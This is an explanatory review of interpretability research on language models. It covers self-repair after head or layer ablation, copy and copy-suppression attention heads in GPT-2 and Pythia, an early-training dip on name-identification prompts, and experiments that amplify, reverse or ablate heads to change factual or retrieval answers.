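Both versions make the remark in passing, without a count of prompts. It can't be guaranteed for every prompt, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that greedy decoding missed the right name about a fifth of the time, and the negative heads might cause some of those misses. Ablating both heads and counting how often the argmax changes would settle this. Ablating only one would understate their joint effect, because the other would partly replace it.

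### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small had learned to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

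The prompts asked for facts that the model knew, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. McGrath and colleagues measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first, after subtracting the average logit of the whole vocabulary. For each layer they compared

direct effect = the amount that the layer's own output adds to this logit

total effect = this logit after the layer's ablation − this logit before it

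The researchers calculated each layer's direct effect with the final rescaling held fixed, then ablated the layer by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of the ablation was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and might also deprive later layers of information they need. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers.

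To find out why, they ablated one attention layer at a time and recalculated the direct effects of all the others. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the top token, while the other attention layers barely changed. Many later MLPs that had been lowering that token's logit now lowered it less. This resembles the two kinds of repair in GPT-2 small, where one part adds more and another subtracts less, but the experiment treats whole layers and does not identify copy suppression.

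McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, but they acknowledge that the comparison is loose, since sometimes only one later part grows in importance and the compensation is incomplete on average. They describe the evidence from their first examples as largely anecdotal, and they note that the effect of an ablation also varied considerably with the prompt that supplied the substitute output. They have broader evidence that direct and total effects disagree, because they measured the disagreement across all the layers and the whole set of facts.

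### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs after ablating a single head on ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on other text, over a million tokens from the model's training data. They also tested other model families and sizes. Because most heads matter only occasionally, they looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete.

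Averages hide how much compensation for a removed head varies between tokens. On some tokens the later components hardly compensated, and on others they overcompensated, so the right token's logit was higher without the head. For L20H14 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect was sometimes large but had no clear correlation with the effect of ablation. Later layers did not restore a fixed share of the lost contribution in these results, so you can't recover a head's direct effect by correcting its measured total effect by a fixed percentage.

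### Repair by rescaling

The results included self-repair for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, even though no attention head or MLP comes after them. In the Pythia models, a layer's attention heads and MLP process the same input in parallel, so a head in the last layer can affect only the final sum and its rescaling. Layer normalisation is therefore the only possible source of this repair.

Layer normalisation divides the final vector by a scaling factor S, which is proportional to the vector's length. If ablating a head changes this factor to S′, then

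change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

A head that promotes the right token often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing its output shortens the vector. S′ is then smaller than S, and dividing by it enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

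The equation also implies that rescaling usually repairs a logit difference less than it repairs a single logit, because the repair grows with the original score. With the same head and a logit difference of 3.5, the change is 0.02 × 3.5 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.44, so rescaling restores only 0.06 of the 0.5 lost. Rescaling also cannot return a token to first place. Apart from any fixed offsets a model adds to its logits, it multiplies them all by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged. If an ablation has put "the" ahead of "Mary", "the" stays ahead even when a larger scale widens the gap between "Mary" and "John".

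Rushing and Nanda checked the scaling factors for L11H2 in Pythia-160M, again on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The vector became shorter on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when the head had been helping it, so a researcher who saw only the total effect would conclude that the head was harmful.

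Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to rescaling. Another part comes from a small number of MLP neurons, which vary from prompt to prompt. These neurons normally erase some of what earlier components wrote, and they erase less of it after an ablation. Nobody has established why self-repair happens. Rushing and Nanda speculate that each layer slightly improves the current prediction, so later layers would correct an error whether it came from an earlier layer or from an ablation.

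### Layers that reverse one another

In several newer models, later layers also undo part of what earlier layers write even when nothing has been ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. The similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, and the opposition occurred mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. Layers further apart did not oppose each other this way. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not have the pattern, so it probably doesn't explain the self-repair on IOI in GPT-2 small.

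Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the one before it by multiplying the earlier layer's contribution by values from 0 to 2 before the next layer read it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed it entirely, the next layer tended to write in the missing direction, most strongly in the early layers. This looks like self-repair, but they caution that removing a whole layer puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the compensation may come from a separate mechanism.

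The correction is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues approximated each layer's response to small changes in its input, and found directions in which the next layer cancels the change or strengthens it. If a layer answers a small change Δ with λΔ, the stream afterwards contains

Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ)Δ

The values of λ for the strongest directions in the preceding layer's output clustered near −1, where the next layer removes the change completely, and 0.5, where it increases the change by half. Most values were close to 0 among neighbouring layers without the correction pattern.

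If part of a copy head's output lay in a direction with λ near −1, direct logit attribution would include a contribution that the next layer cancels. Ablating the head would then change little, even without a backup head. However, Patrawala and colleagues compared whole layers and did not measure the logits of particular tokens, so how often this happens to copy heads remains unknown.

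## Can a model prefer one name on the metric and output neither?

Yes, at one point early in its training, Pythia-160M gives the repeated name a higher logit than the correct name on about two-thirds of IOI prompts, but greedy decoding outputs neither name on 98.67% of them. Dahiya and Cole Blondin report both results in *Copying Before Suppression*, where they also look for the heads responsible for the wrong preference.

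### A preference between two unlikely tokens

Each Pythia model comes with 154 checkpoints, so researchers can test it on the same prompts at different stages of training. Dahiya and Blondin measured forced-choice accuracy, the share of prompts on which the correct name has a higher logit than the repeated one. Guessing would give 50%. They call the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy the floor.

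| Model | Step at the floor (of 143,000) | Forced-choice accuracy | Mean logit difference | Median rank of repeated name | Median rank of correct name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 2,000 | 31.7% | −0.753 | 7 | 13 |
| Pythia-410M | 2,000 | 29.3% | −0.702 | 10 | 24.5 |
| Pythia-1B | 1,000 | 36.3% | −0.543 | 57 | 98 |

The ranks are over the whole vocabulary, where rank 1 is the most likely token. At the 160M floor, the repeated name has a mean rank of 14.9 and a mean probability of 0.0238, while the correct name has a mean rank of 29.4 and a mean probability of 0.0118. Sampling from the model would produce the repeated name about twice as often as the correct one, but would produce some other token about 96% of the time. Greedy decoding almost never produces either name. The accuracy matches that of a 300-prompt set described elsewhere in the paper. If the greedy result comes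 from the same set, the model output one of the names on only four prompts.

Dahiya and Blondin's evidence supports their claim that the model's relative preference between the names has reversed. It does not show that the model answers "John" when it should answer "Mary". They acknowledge that greedy decoding usually selects neither name, but the 98.67% figure appears only in an appendix, while the main text describes the floor as the point where the model is "most wrong". They report the greedy result only for the 160M model. For the other two models, the median ranks show that each name ranks below first on at least half of the prompts, which is a much weaker result.

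The reversal is robust. In nine other training runs of the 160M model, accuracy at the floor ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%. It was 34.2% with new names and new sentence templates, and 2.9% on 34 hand-written prompts with more varied wording. Dahiya and Blondin also tried two-token names and compared the log probabilities of the complete names. The correct name had the higher log probability on 7.5% of those prompts. All of these checks compare one name with another, so they add no evidence about what the model outputs.

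Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did not report this dip in their earlier study of the same models, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They found that performance generally does not fall once a model has begun to learn a task, and that name mover and copy suppression heads emerge after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens of training. At 2.1 million tokens per step, the lowest points in the table come at about 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens, near the start of that period. The two studies are compatible if the dip comes just before the model begins to learn IOI.

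### Disturbing the second "John"

To find where in the prompt the wrong preference arises, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at one position in layers 3 to 5 of the 160M model. At the second "John" they tried both a vector from a matched prompt in which Alice gives the drink and a random vector of the same length as the original. At the other positions they used only random vectors.

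| Position and replacement | Change in logit difference at the floor | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John", matched prompt | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Second "John", random | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First "John", random | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| "Mary", random | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Token after the first "John", random | −0.815 | −4.450 |

The two replacements at the second "John" have nearly the same effect, so the change comes from losing the original activation rather than from introducing "Alice". This is the only position where the effect changes sign during training. Dahiya and Blondin conclude that the causal role of the activation there changed from harmful to helpful.

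Part of this reversal follows from the sign of the logit difference before the replacement. The matched replacement takes the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200 at the floor, and from 3.790 to −0.333 at the end of training. Both results are close to zero, as we would expect, because without the second "John" each name occurs once and nothing in the sentence identifies the right answer. Removing the preference moves the logit difference toward zero, so it rises at the floor and falls at the end of training. The experiment still ties the preference to this position, since no other replacement brings the logit difference close to zero at both checkpoints.

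*Detection Without Suppression*, an abstract about the same dip, reports almost identical effects of +0.94 and −4.13. Its control, a replacement at a different position, changed the logit difference by 0.000. This would be a weak control if the position came before the second mention. The two prompts are identical up to that point and a transformer never attends to later tokens, so the replacement activation would be identical to the original and could not change anything. The random vectors in the table avoid this problem.

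The abstract also reports that during the dip, a simple classifier could tell from the activation with 99% accuracy whether the name was a repeat, although it reached about 89% even on an untrained model. The activation therefore contains this information, but that does not mean the information causes the wrong preference. Dahiya and Blondin found a direction in the activation that distinguishes repeated names from new ones and subtracted increasing amounts of it. Forced-choice accuracy at the 160M floor fell from 31.7% to 23.0%. It should have risen if this direction had caused the wrong preference. Subtracting control directions left accuracy roughly unchanged.

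They also replaced the second "John" in the prompt with a third name. Over 800 prompts at the 160M floor, the logit difference rose by 0.833 and forced-choice accuracy rose from 30.9% to 50.4%. The logit of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, fell by 0.681, while that of the correct name rose by only 0.152, so more than four-fifths of the gain came from the drop in the wrong name's logit. This split is less certain than the total because it depends on individual logits, which can all shift together.

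If we take the 0.152 at face value and hold the other logits fixed, the correct name's probability would rise from about 1.2% to 1.4%. A gain of 0.833 in the logit difference can therefore leave the correct name almost as unlikely as before. Dahiya and Blondin ran two controls for the edit. Using a different third name gave a very similar gain, and changing a nearby filler word had a much smaller effect.

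### Finding heads that copy the wrong name

Next, Dahiya and Blondin looked for attention heads that create the preference for "John". They chose the heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another, because testing on the same prompts would exaggerate the result.

1. On one set of prompts, they replaced each head's output in turn. They kept a head if replacing it raised both the correct name's probability and its lead over two other names.
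2. On a second set, they ranked the remaining heads by the size of the effect, then fixed the list. The final lists are as long as those from the first stage, so the ranking seems to have removed no heads.
3. On a third set, in which no name occurred twice, they averaged each chosen head's output at the last position. They call this average the control mean.
4. On a fourth set, made up of ordinary IOI prompts, they replaced the outputs of all the chosen heads at once with their control means and measured the change. This set shared no names or templates with the third.

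With ordinary patching, a replacement taken from one prompt about Alice could bring "Alice" into the prediction, and "John" might fall because of the new competitor. The control mean avoids this problem because it averages over many names and both name orders, so it does not carry any particular name.

The replacement raised the logit difference at all four floors tested, including that of a 160M model used for its more frequent checkpoints. The chosen heads had therefore been making the preference worse. At the official 160M floor, the gain was 0.804, roughly as large as the model's original deficit of 0.753, though the two numbers come from different prompts. At 410M and 1B, the gains were 0.285 and 0.381, smaller than the deficits of 0.702 and 0.543.

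This alone does not show that they are copy heads, because a head could favour the repeated name without reading it from the text. In a further experiment, Dahiya and Blondin left the second mention of the name unchanged and replaced only the chosen heads' value vectors at the first mention. These vectors carry the content that a head takes from a position, and the replacements came from a prompt with a different name there. If the heads copy, they should now promote the substituted name.

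At the official 160M floor, the logit of the repeated name fell by 2.025 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.257. The logits moved in the same directions at the other three floors, by 0.36 to 0.76. This is good evidence that the heads together copy the name they read, but it does not show that every head on the list does. Dahiya and Blondin separately examined the five heads that wrote most strongly towards the repeated name in the 160M model, and found that four had the attention and output weights expected of a copy head.

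The chosen heads were also compared with 200 control sets to check whether similar heads would have given the same result. The control heads came from the same layers and were matched on their attention to the names, the size of their output and how strongly they wrote towards the repeated name, among other features. In the official 160M model, the chosen heads raised the logit difference by 1.092 on these prompts, while no control set raised it by more than 0.056. The gap was much smaller in the separately trained model, where the chosen heads raised the logit difference by 0.319 and the best control set raised it by 0.316.

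### The three-name margin

A rise in the logit difference could just mean that "John" has fallen and an unrelated name has taken its place. Dahiya and Blondin therefore added a stricter score, the three-name margin:

three-name margin = logit("Mary") − max[logit("John"), logit("Alice")]

Suppose the logits are 5 for "Mary", 6 for "John", 5.5 for "Alice" (a name that is not in the prompt) and 9 for "the". If an intervention lowers "John" to 4, the logit difference goes from −1 to +1, but the three-name margin only goes from −1 to −0.5 because "Alice" still has a higher logit than "Mary". Greedy decoding outputs "the" both before and after the intervention.

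The table compares the two scores for the control-mean replacement, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Floor | Heads replaced | Change in logit difference | Change in three-name margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained 160M | 12 of 144 | +0.180 (0.004 to 0.362) | +0.115 (−0.072 to 0.292) |
| Official 160M | 21 of 144 | +0.804 (0.529 to 1.132) | +0.501 (0.209 to 0.846) |
| Official 410M | 17 of 384 | +0.285 (0.179 to 0.388) | +0.226 (0.103 to 0.345) |
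| Official 1B | 22 of 128 | +0.381 (0.165 to 0.640) | +0.139 (−0.064 to 0.404) |

The interval for the logit difference excludes zero at all four floors, though only just in the first row, and the interval for the three-name margin excludes zero at two. These intervals account for the tendency of prompts built from the same template to give similar results, and they are wide partly because there were only three or four templates. Less strict intervals, which ignore the templates, lie above zero for all eight changes. Dahiya and Blondin rightly base their general conclusion on the logit difference alone. In the experiment that substituted a name at the first mention, the three-name margin rose at every floor and both kinds of interval excluded zero.

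The three-name margin rules out one way the logit difference can mislead, but it still leaves out the tokens that greedy decoding usually selects at the 160M floor.

### A suppression head that develops later

Other work supports the earlier description of L8H9 as a head that suppresses "John" in the trained 160M model. Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression heads help Pythia on IOI by lowering the wrong name's logit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists L8H9 as one of these heads, along with L9H5, a suppression head in the same model that lowers the right name's logit, much as L10H7 does in GPT-2 small. One model can therefore contain copy suppression heads with opposite effects on the logit difference.

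Dahiya and Blondin followed L8H9 back through training.

| Training step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect along the logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (floor) | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

L8H9 does almost nothing at the floor, then changes sharply within a thousand steps as accuracy recovers. The corresponding heads in the 410M and 1B models are also nearly inactive at their floors. Multiplying L8H9's output at the floor by 16 moved the logit difference only from −0.753 to −0.535, so the early head is not simply a weak version of the later one.

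They then transplanted the head. They took its parameters from the end of training, put them into the same head at the floor and left the rest of the early model as it was. The share of the gap that this closed is

share closed = (LD_transplant − LD_floor) / (LD_final − LD_floor)

| Model | Logit difference at the floor | After the transplant | End of training | Share closed | Forced-choice accuracy after the transplant |
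|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.753 | 0.849 | 3.790 | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| 410M | −0.702 | 1.876 | 3.093 | 67.9% | 89.3% |
| 1B | −0.543 | 0.984 | 3.226 | 40.5% | 81.0% |

One head is enough to reverse the average preference in all three models. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed between −4.7% and 10.7% of the gap, so the effect does not come from trained parameters in general. In the 410M model, Dahiya and Blondin also added the eight heads that promote the correct name most strongly, which raised the share of the gap closed from 67.9% to 88.1%.

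The logit difference is also most likely to exaggerate the change in output in the transplant. If the new head only lowers "John", then "Mary" can rise by at most one rank among all the tokens in the vocabulary, however far "John" falls. The correct name had a mean rank of 29.4 at the 160M floor. The transplanted head may do more than lower one name, and later layers may respond to it, but a forced-choice accuracy of 68.7% is no evidence that the model now outputs "Mary" on many prompts.

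The same order of events appears in two GPT-2 models that a Stanford group trained separately. At step 1,500, when both models preferred the repeated name, replacing the head that would later suppress that name changed the logit difference by about −0.002. At the end of training, the same replacement changed it by −1.928 in one model and −1.506 in the other. The suppression head is L10H10 in the first model and L10H7 in the second. The latter has the same label as the head in GPT-2 small but is a different head.

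### Replacing the suppression head at the end of training

Dahiya and Blondin also mean-ablated each suppression head at the end of training, with a separate average for each sentence template.

| Model | Logit difference before | After | Relative drop | Forced-choice accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 3.790 | 1.131 | 70% | 77.7% |
| 410M | 3.093 | 1.337 | 57% | 90.0% |
| 1B | 3.226 | 1.634 | 49% | 99.3% |

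Without the heads, the logit difference in the 160M model falls by 2.66, but the correct name still has a higher logit than the repeated one on 78% of prompts. In the 1B model, the logit difference falls by half, and the preferred name changes on almost no prompts. The heads contribute to the size of the preference, but on most prompts the lead is large enough that the same name stays ahead without them.

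Greedy decoding cannot output the correct name more often than the forced-choice accuracy, because if "John" has a higher logit than "Mary", "Mary" cannot be the argmax token. With L8H9 replaced, the 160M model can therefore output the correct name on at most 77.7% of prompts, but the actual figure may be much lower. At the floor, the limit was 31.7%, and the model output either name on only 1.33% of prompts. The gap between the limit and the actual rate is probably smaller at the end of training, since the fully trained 1B model usually ranked the correct name first in Xu's test.

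Dahiya and Blondin score these interventions by the logit difference, forced-choice accuracy, the three-name margin or the names' own logits. They do not report greedy output or full-vocabulary results for any of them. The first stage of the search for copy heads required the correct name's probability to rise. That probability depends on the whole vocabulary, but this stage used only the direction of the change. They tracked the two names' ranks through the training of the 160M model, but only without interventions. Their results support the claim that the copy heads and the suppression heads alter the preference between the names, but the effect on the model's next token remains unmeasured.

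### When the wrong answer reaches the output

One experiment in the paper does score the output against every possible answer, though it uses very small models and an artificial task. Dahiya and Blondin trained two-layer transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90% to 98% of examples the symbols were all different and the right answer was the last one. In the rest, the first symbol appeared again in third place and the right answer was the middle one:

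x, y, z → z

a, b, a → b

A model that has learned only the common rule will answer "a" to the second kind of sequence. The model's prediction can be any of the 50 or 100 symbols, so guessing would give an accuracy of 2% or 1% on these sequences. All ten training runs fell below that level at some point, which means the models' actual predictions were then worse than chance. The Pythia models scored worse than chance only in a comparison between two names.

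The experiment shows that training on a common copying rule and a rarer exception is enough to produce a temporary failure, but Dahiya and Blondin do not claim that Pythia's failure has the same cause. The artificial task also cannot reproduce Pythia's output at the floor, where "the" ranks above both names, because every symbol in the task is a possible answer.

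## When has changing these heads changed what the model says?

Researchers have changed a large share of a model's answers by amplifying or reversing only one to three attention heads. Both interventions are stronger than removing the heads. Most of these experiments use prompts that contradict a fact the model learned in training. Researchers then count how often the model copies the false answer from the prompt and how often it gives the true one.

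### Amplifying two suppression heads

In GPT-2 small, the two heads that suppress "Mary" on IOI also suppress false answers. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They built 10,000 of these from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each fact with a plausible false alternative. GPT-2 small favoured the true answer over the false one on about 4% of the prompts, and Pythia-6.9B did so on about 30%.

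By direct logit attribution, the four heads in GPT-2 small that most favour the false answer include all three name movers from IOI. The negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, supply about 70% of the total contribution favouring the true answer. Both attend mainly to the false answer and lower its logit, L10H7 by 1.13 on average and L11H10 by 1.05. Neither adds more to the true answer's logit than is typical for its layer, so they favour "Apple" only by making "Google" less likely.

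When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads, the number of true answers fell by 84%, from 413 to 65. The share of true answers fell by only 3.5 percentage points, from 4.13% to 0.65%, because there were few to begin with.

Amplification had a much larger effect. They multiplied the attention from the last position to the false answer by a factor α,

A(last position, false answer) → α · A(last position, false answer)

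and left every other attention weight as it was. They tried values of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and kept 5, which gave the most true answers. In GPT-2 small, changing this one weight in each of the two heads raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, changing one weight in each of three heads raised it from 30% to 50%.

Ortu and colleagues describe these shares as comparisons between the two answers, so a third token could outrank both. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated the experiment and counted the tokens that GPT-2 small predicted. The model predicted the true answer 412 times in 10,000 without the change and 5,032 times with α at 5. Setting the two weights to zero reduced the count to 65, the same as in the original ablation. When they amplified random heads in the same layers by up to 10, the model mostly still predicted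 the false answer.

The amplified heads no longer work as they normally do. If a head gives the false answer more than 0.2 of its attention, multiplying that weight by 5 raises it above one, which the head could never do itself. The experiment shows that these heads can control the answer, but it overstates how much they control it at their normal strength.

### Reversing one head in Pythia-1.4b

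*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) measured generated sentences instead of single tokens. Its 62,992 prompts pair every country with every wrong capital, in the form "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". For this prompt, an answer counted as memorised if it contained "Warsaw" and as in-context if it contained "London".

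They used the logit difference only to find candidate heads, by calculating how much each head contributed to the difference between the two cities on 200 prompts. They then multiplied the value vectors of the most promising heads by various amounts and chose the head that changed the most answers in the generated text.

The strongest head was 15.7 in Pythia-1.4b, which favours the memorised city. Multiplying its value vectors by a negative number reverses the sign of its output. On the full set of prompts, this raised in-context answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%. The opposite change was harder to produce, as amplifying the same head raised memorised answers only to 50%.

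Much of the gain came with a change in how the answers began. Before the intervention, 7,961 answers started with "The capital of [country] is". Afterwards 57,440 did, and 92% of those (about 52,800) gave the in-context city. These made up nearly all the in-context answers from the altered model. For one prompt about Antigua and Barbuda, the original model answered that the country was its own capital. With the head reversed, the model repeated the false sentence from the prompt.

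Yu and colleagues suggest that reversing the head makes the model rely more on the prompt and copy from it, though they say this needs more testing. If they are right, the intervention works partly by changing the words that lead up to the city. A logit difference between "London" and "Warsaw" at the end of the prompt wouldn't show this, because neither city is the next token in these answers.

It is also unclear whether head 15.7 suppresses copying, because the logit difference doesn't show whether the head raises the logit of "Warsaw" or lowers that of "London". The head's weights are associated with many place names, which is consistent with recalling geographical facts but doesn't rule out suppression.

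The same intervention failed on CounterFact, which covers many subjects besides capital cities. Memorised and in-context answers both became less common, and the model more often gave an answer that was neither. The head and the multiplier had been chosen for capital cities.

### What takes the place of the suppressed answer

If the logit of "Google" is lowered enough, the token with the next-highest logit becomes the top prediction, and that token need not be "Apple". Campregher and colleagues found that the true answer often became GPT-2 small's top prediction because the prompt already contained it. In 62.3% of the prompts, it was part of the subject's name.

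| GPT-2 small, α = 10 | Prompts | True answer | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer appears in the subject | 6,229 | 71% | not stated |
| True answer does not appear in the subject | 3,771 | 23% | 45% |

Without the hint, the model was about twice as likely to output some third token as to output the true answer. With the hint, it could switch from copying one word in the prompt to copying another, so a true answer isn't good evidence that it recalled a fact. The hint mattered less in Pythia-6.9B. On prompts without the hint, amplification raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

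Campregher and colleagues then replaced the false statement in the prompt with a true one, that Apple developed the iPhone, and had the model complete the same sentence. Amplifying the heads made the models less accurate, which suggests that the heads don't suppress only falsehoods. GPT-2 small gave the right answer less than 90% of the time with α at 5 and less than 70% with α at 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% with α at 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

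They conclude that the heads suppress copying in general, whether the copied answer is true or false. The true-statement test is strong evidence for this conclusion, which also agrees with what McDougall and colleagues found for L10H7 on ordinary text. Amplifying these heads can therefore make a model more accurate when its prompt is false and less accurate when its prompt is true.

### Other prompts and a larger model

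The second reproduction, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), began by correcting the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that each model completes correctly without the false statement, but GPT-2 small met this condition on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. The main result still held on 6,098 properly filtered prompts, where amplifying L10H7 and L11H10 by 5 raised the share of true answers from 5% to about 45%.

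They also changed the second half of the prompt from a repeated sentence to a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". This alone brought true answers to about half, as many as amplification had achieved with the repeated sentence. The table shows what happened when they did both. (Their paper calls the amplification "ablation", although it strengthens the heads.)

| GPT-2 small | True answers | False answers | Neither |
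|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence, original model | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence, heads amplified | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question, original model | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question, heads amplified | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

The zeros arise because Dotsinski and colleagues kept only prompts on which the original model gave one of the two answers. They report that amplification raised true answers to 94% on the questions, but this percentage excludes every prompt where the model gave neither answer. Out of all 4,329 questions, the share is 64%. False answers fell by 1,996 while true answers rose by only 593, so most of the lost false answers were replaced by something other than the true answer. Comparing only the two expected answers hides this, as a logit difference would.

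With the repeated sentence, the model gave the true answer in nearly every case where it stopped giving the false one. This may be because a company name almost has to follow "iPhone was developed by", while many words can follow "Answer:".

The prompt's subject and opening word also mattered. Over half of the original GPT-2 prompts concerned vehicles or computers, and many named products that begin with the maker's name, such as the Honda Aviator. With the heads amplified, true answers outnumbered false ones only in those two categories and in "Internet and Telecom". When the amplified model gave one of the two answers, it gave the true one 50% of the time if the prompt opened with "Validate" and 31% of the time if it opened with "Review".

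In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues amplified the two heads that most favoured the true answer and, in a separate test, switched off the head that most favoured the false answer. Neither change had much effect, and the share of true answers rose only from 15% to 22%. They could not tell whether the choice between answers depends on more heads in Llama or whether direct logit attribution had identified the wrong ones. The first explanation would fit the small direct effects that McDougall and colleagues found for suppression heads in Llama-2.

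### Removing heads that retrieve an answer

Removing heads can also change a model's output, at least if researchers remove enough of the right ones. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) studied retrieval heads, which carry information from a passage in a long text to the answer. Some are copy heads, but others write something different from the token they attend to. For example, if a text mentions that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower and the question asks who lives in Paris, a head could attend to "Eiffel Tower" and raise the logit of "Yuki".

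Their score starts from the amount that a head adds to the answer's logit from each earlier position j,

c(j) = A(i, j) · u(answer) · W_OV x(j)

where u(answer) is the answer's unembedding vector. They then compare the passage that contains the answer with the rest of the text:

score = Σ c(j) over the passage − n / (N − n) · Σ c(j) over all other positions

Here n is the length of the passage and N the length of the whole text. The fraction scales the second sum down to what a stretch as long as the passage would contribute on average. In their example, a 12-token passage in a 3,000-token text adds 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens together add 58.3. The fraction reduces the 58.3 to 0.23, so the score is about 4.5. They average the scores over answer tokens and over prompts that the model answered well enough.

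Unlike a logit difference, which compares two tokens, the score compares two parts of the text. A head that raises all names equally therefore gets credit if it reads them from the right passage.

To test the ranking, Gema and colleagues replaced each chosen head's query vector with an average one, so that its attention no longer depended on the question. The models then answered 800 new questions, using up to 50 tokens for each, from NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions share few or no words with the passage. The researchers scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the generated and reference answers share in the same order. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.401 with all its heads intact.

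| How the heads were chosen | ROUGE-L, 5 heads ablated | ROUGE-L, 50 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-contribution score | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Token matching on a literal copying task | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Token matching on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Token matching is an older method that credits a head when it attends most to a token in the passage and the model then outputs that token. Ablating random heads left ROUGE-L between 0.358 and 0.402, however many were ablated. Ablating 50 heads chosen by logit contribution cut the score to almost zero in five of the six models tested, and to about 0.1 in Qwen3-32B.

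A ROUGE-L of zero means that the answers shared essentially no words with the reference, but it does not show what the models wrote instead. The models could still do simple arithmetic and recall well-known facts, so the ablation had not disabled them entirely. Ablating the same 50 heads also lowered accuracy on tasks that were not used to choose them. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a story. The advantage over token matching was less consistent on these tasks. On MuSiQue, removing the heads chosen by token matching did more damage in three of the six models.

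The effect comes more from the heads as a group than from individual heads. Gema and colleagues also patched heads one at a time in two models and measured the change in the logit difference between the right answer and its strongest competitor in the whole vocabulary. Only two of the top ten heads in Qwen3-8B, and three of the top ten in Gemma-3-12B, were the same under both methods. Because of self-repair, testing heads one at a time can miss some that matter together.

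### Why the lowest-ranked heads are not simply suppression heads

One objection to this experiment is that the method selects heads that write towards the answer, so removing them lowers the answer's logit whether or not they retrieve anything. To address this, Gema and colleagues ablated up to 50 heads with the most negative scores. ROUGE-L stayed near its baseline, much as it did when they ablated random heads.

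They say these heads contribute equally large amounts to the answer's logit in absolute size, but mostly from outside the passage. If so, the size of a head's logit contribution is a poor guide to its effect on the output. But their evidence on size is weak. They show that all 50 scores are negative in every model, which establishes the sign but not the size, and they describe a distribution in which most scores are near zero and the large ones are positive.

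A proof in the paper's appendix shows that a head suppressing the answer could also have a negative score. The invented numbers below show how very different heads can have the same score.

| What the head does to the answer's logit | From the passage | From elsewhere, scaled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it, mostly from the passage | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Raises it, mostly from elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
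| Lowers it from the passage | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Lowers it from elsewhere | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A head's rank is therefore not enough to tell whether it is a copy suppression head. Gema and colleagues did not test any of these heads for copy suppression and mentioned it only as a mechanism that may complement retrieval.

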